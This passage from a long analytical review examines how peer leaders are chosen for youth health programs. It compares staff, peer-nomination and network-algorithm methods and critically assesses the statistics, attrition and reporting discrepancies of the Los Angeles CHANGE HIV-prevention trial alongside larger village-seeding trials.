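Schools provide better evidence about how adults pick peer leaders. *A comparison of peer change agent selection methods* (Pickering, Wyman and Valente, 2022) examines Sources of Strength, a suicide-prevention program, in 20 US high schools with 5,746 students. Staff nominated students whose "voices are heard" by others, and adult advisers used the nominations to form a diverse group. The schools invited 959 students, and 459 were still active as leaders at the end of the year, according to the paper's tables (its abstract gives 429).

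The researchers then used survey answers to work out whom other methods would have chosen, though nobody trained these alternative groups. One method took the students whom classmates most often named as leaders, another took those with the most friends, and a third, the keyplayer method from the Chicago study, spread leaders across the network.

Staff had picked only 22 percent of the students whom classmates saw as leaders and 13 percent of the keyplayer group. About 8 percent of all students were peer leaders, so random selection would have produced an overlap of at least 8 percent. Staff therefore agreed with the keyplayer method only slightly more often than expected by chance.

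| Method | Friendship nominations received, compared with the average student (standard deviations) | Other leaders directly connected to each leader |
|---|---|---|
| Staff choice | +0.40 | 1.34 |
| Named as leaders by classmates | +1.13 | 2.17 |
| Most friends | +2.00 | 2.43 |
| Keyplayer | +0.79 | 0.42 |

Staff spread their choices across friendship groups better than degree-based selection would have. The leaders they chose also matched the racial makeup of the schools, while the students classmates named were older and more often white. But staff chose more girls, and their leaders were no closer in the network to students who had attempted suicide than the average student. The keyplayer group was closer to these students and matched the student body on every demographic measure the researchers checked.

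The methods also differed in how well they predicted conversations. In schools where staff had chosen more of the students whom classmates saw as leaders, more students reported that a peer had talked to them about the program. Each extra percentage point of overlap between staff's choices and classmates' choices went with an increase of 0.82 points, after adjusting for school size. For overlap with the keyplayer group, the increase was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Among students with suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, neither kind of overlap clearly predicted conversations.

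This correlation comes from only 20 schools, and other differences between them could explain it. For example, staff who know which students their peers respect may also run the program better. But the correlation suggests that respect matters as well as network position, and the Los Angeles algorithms used only position. Pickering and colleagues suggest combining respected students with others chosen by the keyplayer method.

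### When schools rejected students' choices

The ASSIST smoking-prevention program asks students to choose the leaders, which sometimes causes conflict with staff. Students aged 12 and 13 name classmates they respect, look up to, or consider good leaders in sports and other group activities. The program invites the 18 percent of boys and the 18 percent of girls with the most nominations to become "peer supporters," whatever their grades or behavior.

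*Implementation of a peer-led school based smoking prevention programme* (Dobbie, Purves and colleagues, 2019) describes a staff member overriding the selection of peer leaders, which the Los Angeles record does not. The researchers interviewed staff while ASSIST was running in Scotland between 2014 and 2017. One school's coordinator saw the list of nominated students and withdrew two or three, saying there was "absolutely no way on earth" they could take part. Most schools accepted the students' choices, but some worried that badly behaved students would reflect poorly on the school.

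That reason is about the school's reputation and is weak evidence of whether the students could persuade others not to smoke. *Teachers' perspectives on the implementation of an effective school-based, peer-led smoking intervention* (2008) had already reported that some teachers had similar concerns about including challenging students, and it recommended stressing the importance of peer nomination if the program expanded.

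Students had doubts too. Some told Dobbie and colleagues that classmates had picked their friends, or that certain supporters did not deserve the role and wanted to miss lessons. The program recommends that students fill in the nomination forms under exam conditions, but schools rarely arranged this, so friends would have found it easier to agree on whom to name.

The original ASSIST trial suggests that a program can work despite such doubts. The program reduced the odds of regular smoking by 22 percent, according to *Identifying Well-Connected Opinion Leaders for Informal Health Promotion* (Holliday, Audrey and colleagues, 2015). The researchers compared 355 students nominated by classmates with 1,500 others in ten of the trial's schools. The nominated students were better connected and had ties across the whole year group, including to students at high risk of taking up smoking. Classmates'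 answers to three simple questions had therefore identified well-placed leaders without an algorithm. However, the researchers recorded friendships after the program, so serving as a supporter might have added to a student's ties in the six schools that ran it.

A student whose behavior worries teachers may be one of the few leaders whom students at risk of smoking will listen to. But the teachers may also be right to worry. In the drug-prevention trial described earlier, peer-led classes increased drug use among some students whose friends used drugs. Neither trial shows how the students whom the Scottish school withdrew would have done as leaders. To find out, a program could record staff doubts before training, let the students in question take part unless there is a safety concern, and compare how many conversations they and the other leaders have.

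### What street-involved youth look for

Young people and professionals can also disagree about what makes a good leader. For *Optimal characteristics of peer navigators*, researchers asked 113 people in Canada and Kenya about peer navigators, who have lived on the street and help others get HIV prevention, testing and treatment. About a third were street-involved youth. Respondents marked each of 39 items as essential or less important, and the researchers ranked the items for each group.

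| Item | Youth | Community stakeholders | Healthcare practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring people to services | 1st | 14th | 16th |
| Outreach to youth who have dropped out of care | 2nd | 14th | 10th |
| Strong interpersonal skills | 16th | 5th | 3rd |

The ranks make the disagreement look larger than it was. Across all groups, 85 to 88 percent of respondents called each of these three items essential, so a small difference could move an item many places in the ranking. The groups' overall rankings were fairly similar, and most respondents agreed that navigators should have experience of street life.

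Still, the results suggest that professionals who choose leaders for their social skills may undervalue the practical help and active outreach that young people most want. The Los Angeles peer leaders had a different job, mainly passing on advice to people at the same center. An algorithm that uses only friendship data cannot identify which young people know how to get a friend to a clinic or would approach a stranger.

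The interviews also show why staff might reasonably turn someone down. A healthcare provider in London, Ontario, warned that people who became navigators too soon after leaving a difficult situation might fall back into old patterns. Respondents at all five sites worried about burnout. Navigators have a more demanding job than the Los Angeles leaders did, but the same concern could apply to a leader who is still homeless.

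### Involving people before the algorithm chooses

The Los Angeles researchers met regularly with a community advisory board of representatives from each drop-in center and members of the research team. According to Wilder and colleagues, the researchers used these meetings to report on progress, explain their methods and share information that could help the centers with other work. Wilder and colleagues call community trust essential to the trial, but they do not mention any decision that the board changed or say whether young people sat on it. A board with a say in the objective could have discussed how much to favor youth at high risk, or when staff should be able to reject a recommendation.

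Young people were much more willing to name their contacts when researchers explained that a computer program would use the information to help choose peer leaders, though Wilder and colleagues give no figures for this. Unlike the planned justifications for staff, these explanations described what the program was actually doing, and they improved the information it received. They could also have encouraged some participants to name more friends in the hope of being chosen, since leaders were paid.

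Newer software lets health workers state their priorities in ordinary words. In 2024 Nikhil Behari and colleagues, including Milind Tambe from the Los Angeles team, described such a tool for ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that uses an algorithm to decide which mothers its health workers should call. A user might ask the tool to favor a particular group of women. A language model turns the request into a formula for the algorithm to maximize, tests it in simulation and revises it. The researchers tested the tool itself only in simulation.

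A similar tool could let staff at a drop-in center change the objective instead of rejecting names one at a time. If staff asked in words to prioritize the youth at highest risk of HIV, the software would have to set how much priority to give them. In the eight-person example, C, D and E have the highest risk, and the program counts only the people whom leaders reach. It would still train A and F if these three had a weight of 3, but would train A and B if they had a weight of 4. Staff would need to see both pairs, and whom each would reach, to know which matched their request.

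## Judging whether the program changed behavior

The Los Angeles trial tested whether a peer-led program changed young people's behavior, while the 2016 pilots mainly showed whether they heard the message. Fewer young people had anal sex without a condom in the networks where CHANGE chose the leaders than in networks with no program. But the trial provides little evidence that CHANGE chose better leaders than degree-based selection did, and its other results don't fit well with how the algorithm was meant to help.

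### How the trial worked

The trial took place at three drop-in centers: My Friend's Place, the Youth Center on Highland and Safe Place for Youth. Each center hosted three rounds, each with different young people. The researchers used CHANGE to choose the leaders in one round and degree-based selection in another. In the remaining round, they trained nobody and only ran the surveys. Youth in these observation rounds still had the centers' usual services, which included condoms and weekly HIV testing on site.

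The nine rounds produced nine networks of 54 to 96 people. In total, the CHANGE networks had 253 youth, the degree-based networks had 209 and the observation networks had 251. Rice and colleagues report training a fifth of the youth in each network that had a program. They surveyed participants at the start, after one month and after three months. About two-thirds took the one-month survey, and 58 percent took the three-month survey.

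The surveys asked participants to list up to five sexual partners from the past month. For each partner, participants reported whether they used a condom the last time they had vaginal or anal sex with that partner. Participants counted as having had condomless sex if they reported it with at least one partner, and those with no partners counted as not having had it. Participants also reported when they last took an HIV test and answered six questions about HIV, such as whether it can spread through a shared glass.

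The table gives the results at the start, at one month and at three months, in that order. The first three rows are percentages of those who answered, and the last is the average share of quiz questions they got right.

| Outcome | CHANGE | Degree-based | Observation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | 27, 18, 18 | 34, 35, 24 | 22, 21, 24 |
| Vaginal sex without a condom | 36, 30, 20 | 42, 43, 31 | 46, 35, 40 |
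| HIV test in the past six months | 74, 82, 75 | 67, 80, 74 | 73, 81, 83 |
| HIV knowledge | 58, 69, 65 | 56, 64, 63 | 57, 63, 59 |

### What the odds ratios mean

Rice and colleagues compared the groups using odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At the start, 69 of the 253 youth in the CHANGE networks reported condomless anal sex, so the odds were 69/184, or 0.375. At three months, 27 of 154 reported it, so the odds were 27/127, or 0.213. The odds fell to 0.57 times their starting value.

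In the observation networks, the odds rose over the same period from 54/197 to 36/116, or to 1.13 times their starting value. The odds ratio is one change divided by the other, 0.57 / 1.13 = 0.50. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds changed by the same factor in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means they fell further, or rose less, under CHANGE.

The published ratios come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants, such as age and sexual orientation. The estimates below compare each program with observation only. Most come from the 2020 preprint by Rice and colleagues, and the degree-based figure for vaginal sex comes from the conference paper by Wilder and colleagues. The 95 percent confidence intervals are in parentheses. If an interval includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

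| Outcome | CHANGE | Degree-based |
|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | 0.69 (0.49 to 0.98) | 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17) |
| Vaginal sex without a condom | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.05) | 0.88 (not significant) |
| HIV test in the past six months | 0.81 (0.58 to 1.12) | 0.99 (0.64 to 1.53) |
| HIV knowledge | 4 points higher | 4 points higher |

These figures seem to describe the change from one survey to the next. Over two steps, 0.69 × 0.69 gives 0.48, close to the 0.50 from the raw counts.

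Neither program achieved a ratio above 1 for HIV testing, which would have indicated a benefit, although testing rose in all three groups. The gain in knowledge came largely from the peer leaders, whose scores rose 11 points more than other participants'. Once the model separated leaders from everyone else, the programs' advantage in knowledge shrank to 2 points and was no longer significant. Leaders also became more likely to have taken an HIV test (odds ratio 1.82).

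### Behavior changed more than knowledge did

The trial found roughly the opposite of what we would expect if CHANGE spread the message widely. In that case, its advantage should show up first in conversations and knowledge, and less clearly in behavior, which depends on many other things.

DiGuiseppi and colleagues counted how many people each participant had talked to about HIV, testing, condoms and preventive medicine. The number stayed flat in the observation networks and grew under both programs. The estimated growth was 0.22 for CHANGE and 0.40 for degree-based selection, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The rise in conversations helped explain the gain in knowledge but not the fall in condomless sex.

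HIV testing was a hard outcome to improve. About seven in ten participants had already taken a recent test, and every participant could get tested at the center every week. The survey may also have reminded people in every group to get tested. And because the survey question covered the previous six months, a test taken shortly before the program still counted at the three-month survey.

Condomless anal sex fell without a matching gain in knowledge, which is harder to explain. Leaders may have changed what their friends thought was normal without teaching them new facts, and a quiz about HIV would not measure that change. Rice and colleagues note that some researchers blame earlier failures of peer-led programs on too much health education and too little effort to change norms. But if conversations had changed norms, condom use should have improved most where conversations increased most,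 and DiGuiseppi and colleagues did not find that.

Reporting could also have changed. Participants described their own behavior, and those who had spent weeks hearing about condoms may have been less willing to admit going without one. This would make both programs look better compared with the observation group, whether or not behavior had changed.

The result could also be due to chance. Four outcomes and two programs make eight comparisons with the observation group. After the model separated out the leaders, only condomless anal sex under CHANGE differed significantly. If neither program had any effect and the eight comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three.

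Other programs have also struggled to change condom use. *Results of a Randomized Wait-List Controlled Trial of CAYA* reports a 450-person trial of a nurse-led program for youth experiencing homelessness. Use of medicine to prevent HIV increased more among those who received the program, but condom use did not. A peer-led program might change condom use, since friends have more influence than nurses over what seems normal, but this result is a reason to want more evidence.

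### Did CHANGE do better than degree-based selection?

Rice and colleagues conclude that CHANGE has substantial advantages over degree-based selection. Their main evidence is that condomless anal sex fell significantly under CHANGE, compared with the observation group, but not under degree-based selection. The result for CHANGE held after the model separated out the leaders (0.67, interval 0.46 to 0.95), which suggests that young people who had not been trained changed too. Wilder and colleagues describe the trial as the first empirical validation of AI methods for improving health programs that work through social networks.

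However, one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two programs differed. The direct comparison is the ratio of the two estimates, 0.69 / 0.80, or about 0.86. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a plausible range of 0.6 to 1.3 for this ratio. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 45 percent of the time.

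The raw figures are even closer. Over three months, the share reporting condomless anal sex fell by 9.7 percentage points in the CHANGE networks and 9.6 in the degree-based ones.

The researchers also argue that CHANGE worked faster. Their one direct comparison of the two programs, on condomless anal sex from the start to the one-month survey, favored CHANGE, with an odds ratio of 0.43 (interval 0.19 to 0.97). They suggest that popular leaders share many of the same friends, so their message takes longer to reach everyone else.

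This is the best evidence for CHANGE over degree-based selection, but it is weak. Rice and colleagues call the comparison post hoc, meaning they made it after the main analysis. They could have made 18 such comparisons, given two kinds of condomless sex, three pairs of groups and three possible intervals between surveys. On average, about one would be significant by chance.

Degree-based selection also caught up, as condomless anal sex fell by 11 points in its networks between the first and third months and hardly changed in the CHANGE networks. For vaginal sex, most of CHANGE's improvement came after the first month, which does not fit the idea that CHANGE works faster. Condomless vaginal sex also fell by 11 points in the first month in the observation networks, which had no program, so a change of that size can happen for other reasons.

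The timing raises another doubt. The researchers recruited leaders over three weeks, and the one-month survey asked about sex in the past month. If that survey came a month after the first one, there was very little time for leaders to talk to their friends and for those friends to change their behavior.

### Nine networks, not 713 separate people

The model adjusted for which center participants used but otherwise treated them as independent, even though the program depends on young people influencing each other. One persuasive leader, or one conflict that split a group of friends, could have affected a whole network. Adjusting for the center removes lasting differences between centers, but not the effects of something that happened in only one round.

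Even a small effect of this kind matters. Suppose that 2 percent of the variation in how much people changed came from the network they belonged to. At three months, an average of 46 people per network answered the survey. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (46 − 1) × 0.02, or 1.9, so the 414 respondents would provide only as much information as 218 independent people. CHANGE's interval for condomless anal sex would then widen to about 0.43 to 1.11, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

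Comparisons between the two ways of choosing leaders are also limited because each had only three networks. If the methods were equally good, CHANGE would still do better at all three centers by chance one time in eight.

The trial was not randomized. Rice and colleagues explain that they could not assign individuals at random because youth in the same network talk to each other. But they could have randomized the order of the three rounds at each center. This would have kept the researchers' choices from influencing the schedule, although with nine networks the groups could still have differed by chance.

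The groups differed at the start. Condomless anal sex was much more common in the degree-based networks (34 percent) than in the observation networks (22 percent). A rate that is unusually high by chance tends to fall later, and the rate in the observation networks had the least room to fall. The CHANGE networks had the largest share of lesbian, gay, bisexual, questioning or asexual youth, at 47 percent, compared with 35 percent in the degree-based networks. The model adjusts for sexual orientation, but it cannot adjust for differences that the survey did not measure.

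### A different question for a quarter of one group

The 54 youth in the first degree-based network answered a different question about condoms, which was how often they had used one in the past month. Anyone who answered "most of the time" or less counted as having had condomless sex. Someone who used a condom eight times out of ten would therefore count in this network, but in the others they would count only if they had gone without one the last time they had sex with one of their partners.

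This probably raised the starting figure for the degree-based group. Its effect on the change over time is harder to predict, because someone could start using condoms much more often and still answer "most of the time."

The same 54 people did not answer the survey's questions about relationships and housing, both of which the final model uses. Standard software drops people with missing answers. If that happened here, the degree-based estimates use data from two networks instead of three.

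This network may also be the 2016 degree-based pilot, which took place at the same center and was almost the same size. One of the CHANGE networks may be the CHANGE pilot, since both had 64 members. If the trial included these pilots, the researchers had seen some of its results before it ended, including how few people the degree-based leaders had reached.

### Who was missing at the end

By the three-month survey, the researchers had lost 39 percent of the CHANGE and observation groups and 48 percent of the degree-based group. Dropout can look like a change in behavior if the people who leave differ from those who stay.

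In the CHANGE networks, 69 people reported condomless anal sex at the start and 27 at the end, while 99 people dropped out. If nobody had changed their behavior, 42 of those 99 (42 percent) would have reported condomless anal sex at the start, compared with 18 percent of those who stayed. Wilder and colleagues report that dropping out was unrelated to sexual risk, so attrition is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

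Missed follow-ups could still distort the results in other ways. *A Longitudinal Exploration of How Connections to Staff Facilitate Efficacy*, which uses data from the same program, reports that 53 percent of youth missed at least one. Peer leaders were less likely to miss one, and youth living on the street were more likely to. The later surveys therefore overrepresent peer leaders, who improved most in knowledge and testing, and underrepresent the youth who were hardest to reach.

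### Where the published accounts disagree

The trial's accounts differ on several points, and the journal article is the best guide because it is later and more detailed. It reports that the researchers trained 20 percent of youth, while the conference paper gives about 15 percent. For the CHANGE networks, those percentages correspond to about 51 and 38 leaders.

The journal article also reports that youth who missed both follow-ups knew less about HIV and were more likely to be in the degree-based group. This does not contradict the conference paper's finding about sexual risk, but it shows that loss to follow-up was not random.

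The preprint's abstract gives starting rates of condomless anal sex of 24.0 percent for CHANGE and 38.5 percent for degree-based selection. These rates do not match the counts elsewhere in the preprint or in the journal article. A conference abstract by Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2021), *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Network-Based, HIV Prevention for Youth Experiencing Homelessness*, repeats the rates and reports that knowledge rose most under CHANGE. The preprint, however, reports equal gains in knowledge for the two programs, whether or not the model separated out the leaders.

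The journal article also contains an error. Its abstract reports a P value below 0.001 for CHANGE's effect on condomless anal sex, but the body of the article reports 0.03, which is weaker evidence.

### Larger trials of choosing people by their networks

Other researchers have tested similar ideas in many more networks. These trials did not use CHANGE, but most included a group with randomly chosen leaders, which the Los Angeles trial lacked.

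| Trial | Networks | Who received the information first | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras, published 2015 | 32 villages | Friends of random people | More use of vitamin coupons, no clear difference for water-purification coupons |
| Haryana, India | 521 villages | People whom villagers named as good at spreading news | 21 percent more children vaccinated |
| Honduras, published 2024 | 176 villages | Friends of random people | More efficient for 34 of 117 outcomes |

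The larger Honduras trial, reported in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024), is the most thorough. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy and infant care. The researchers randomly assigned each village a method of choosing households and a share of households to visit, from none to all. They then surveyed everyone, including people the health workers had never visited.

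When the program chose friends of random people, it needed fewer households to reach a given level of change across a village. Effects extended to friends of friends. But knowledge spread more easily than behavior, the reverse of what the Los Angeles trial found. Only 18 of the 117 outcomes showed a significant effect on people in households that received no visits, though this is more than the roughly six expected by chance.

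The result from India that Lee and Jo describe suggests that asking a simple question can identify good messengers. Villagers named people who could spread information widely, and nobody had to map who knew whom. A center could ask young people the same question. But the evidence is less precise than the 21 percent figure suggests. Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2018) note in *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* that the vaccine trial and a related trial with a lottery had very wide confidence intervals, even with 734 villages between them.

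Chin and colleagues also question the first Honduras trial. It had 5,773 participants, but because people in a village influence each other, its true sample size may be closer to 32. In three of the eight villages they examined, the people researchers chose at random were better connected than those chosen as friends.

They then looked for evidence in two experiments that had chosen people at random for other reasons. By chance, some of the chosen groups resembled those that would have resulted from asking people to name friends. They gave those groups more weight to estimate what would have happened if every village had used that method. For example, if a group was twice as likely under friend selection as under random selection, its village counted double.

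In 150 Chinese villages, choosing friends would have lowered the share of farmers who bought crop insurance by about 4 percentage points. In 28 US middle schools with an anti-bullying program, it would have added about 0.1 reported conflicts per student. Both results are uncertain, with P values of 0.10 and 0.08 in the most conservative tests. After reweighting, the villages provided only as much information for the insurance estimate as about 28 equally weighted villages. Still, neither experiment supports the idea that better-connected people are reliably better messengers.

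Chin and colleagues suggest that the surveys may have recorded the wrong friendships, or that influential people may be harder to persuade. In *The Influence "Paradox"*, Hsiao and Christakis (2026) offer another explanation, based on theory, simulations and a new analysis of the 32 Honduran villages. When most ties run through a few popular people, other people have few ties to each other. A person who needs encouragement from several friends before changing their behavior is then less likely to get it. Choosing popular people works worse in such networks, especially for behavior that needs a lot of encouragement.

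This might help explain why degree-based selection has disappointing results, but it does not necessarily favor CHANGE. Chin and colleagues point out that if people need to hear from several friends before they change their behavior, spreading leaders across the network may be worse than choosing the best-connected people. An algorithm that spreads information well could therefore be a poor choice for changing condom use.

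### Would random leaders do as well?

The Los Angeles trial had no group with randomly chosen leaders, so it cannot show whether either method was better than choosing leaders at random. The eight-person example from the first section, again with p = 0.5 and one attempt per tie, shows why this matters.

| Leaders | Expected number informed | Of whom not leaders |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (highest degree) | 4.25 | 2.25 |
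| Two people at random | 4.47 | 2.47 |
| A and F (best pair) | 5.41 | 3.41 |
| Three people at random | 5.61 | 2.61 |

In this network, two randomly chosen leaders inform more people on average than the two people with the most friends. An algorithm could therefore beat degree-based selection here and still be no better than random selection. This small network makes degree-based selection look especially bad, but the same could be true at a real center where popular youth all know each other.

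The last row illustrates an argument from *Just a Few Seeds More* (2025). Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi studied the independent cascade model of spread, which CHANGE also uses, in many kinds of random networks. They found that either training a few more people, chosen at random, spreads information further than training the best people, or even the best people spread it only a little. Stanford GSB's *Are Influencers Overrated?* gives an example in which seven random people reach about as many others as the best five.

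For a drop-in center, the argument depends on what an extra leader costs. Going from five leaders to seven is a 40 percent increase, so a center that planned to train 12 would need about 17. At the trial's payment rates, five more leaders could cost up to $1,000, plus staff time for check-ins and at least one more training session. CHANGE needs only about 12 interviews in a network of 60. Information about friendships may therefore be cheaper than more leaders, unlike in a campaign that only has to text each person it adds.

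The comparison also depends on whether the program counts the leaders. In the example, three random leaders beat the best pair only because the total includes the leaders themselves. Without them, the best pair informs 3.41 people and three random leaders inform 2.61. In the Los Angeles trial, though, the clearest gains in knowledge and testing were among the leaders. If the training itself helps most, a center might do better to train more people, even if it chooses them less carefully.

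### Has anyone used CHANGE since?

In 2021 Rice and colleagues wrote that they intended to put the algorithm online, free for any community agency, and that agencies might need more research on how to use it. No one has published a replication of the trial or a report of a center running CHANGE without the original team. The later papers on conversations and on relationships with staff use data from the same program in Los Angeles, so they are not independent tests.

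### What a new program should fix in advance

A new trial could answer the question the Los Angeles trial left open by giving every network the same training and varying only how leaders are chosen. *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change*, the published plan for the larger Honduras trial, takes this approach by defining the "treatment" as the method of choosing people, separate from the health program they receive. For drop-in centers, the most useful comparison would be between leaders chosen by CHANGE, friends of randomly chosen youth, and randomly chosen youth, with each center using the three methods in random order.

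The researchers should decide before they start which outcome matters most, when they will measure it and which two groups they will compare. They should ask participants in every network the same questions. Asking how many times someone had sex without a condom would detect partial improvement, and asking about HIV tests since the last survey would exclude tests from before the program. With participants' permission, the researchers could confirm those tests in the center's records.

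Results for leaders and non-leaders should be reported separately, but the non-leaders are not comparable across selection methods, because degree-based selection removes the most popular youth from that group and random selection does not. Researchers could solve this by running every method on every network before they know which one each network will use, then comparing the young people whom no method picked.

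Another option is to study each leader's contacts. *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes trials that randomly assign some people to training and then survey the friends or partners they name. Researchers can compare the contacts of different kinds of leaders to learn who influences others most. The method assumes that no contact knows more than one randomized participant. This would rarely be true within one drop-in center, so a study would have to recruit from many places.

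Evaluators also have to set the number of networks in advance, and the number they need depends heavily on the outcome they measure. Suppose the change in condomless sex varies between networks with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, mostly because only about 50 people per network answer the survey. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two methods, a trial would need about 40 networks for each method, while the Los Angeles deployment had three.

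Differences in reach may be much larger than differences in behavior, and easier to detect. If one method reached 70 percent of non-leaders and another reached 50 percent, and networks varied by 12 points, about seven networks per method would be enough. A group of centers could manage that in a few years. The comparison would test whether the algorithm increases reach, which it is designed to maximize, but not whether anyone used condoms more often.
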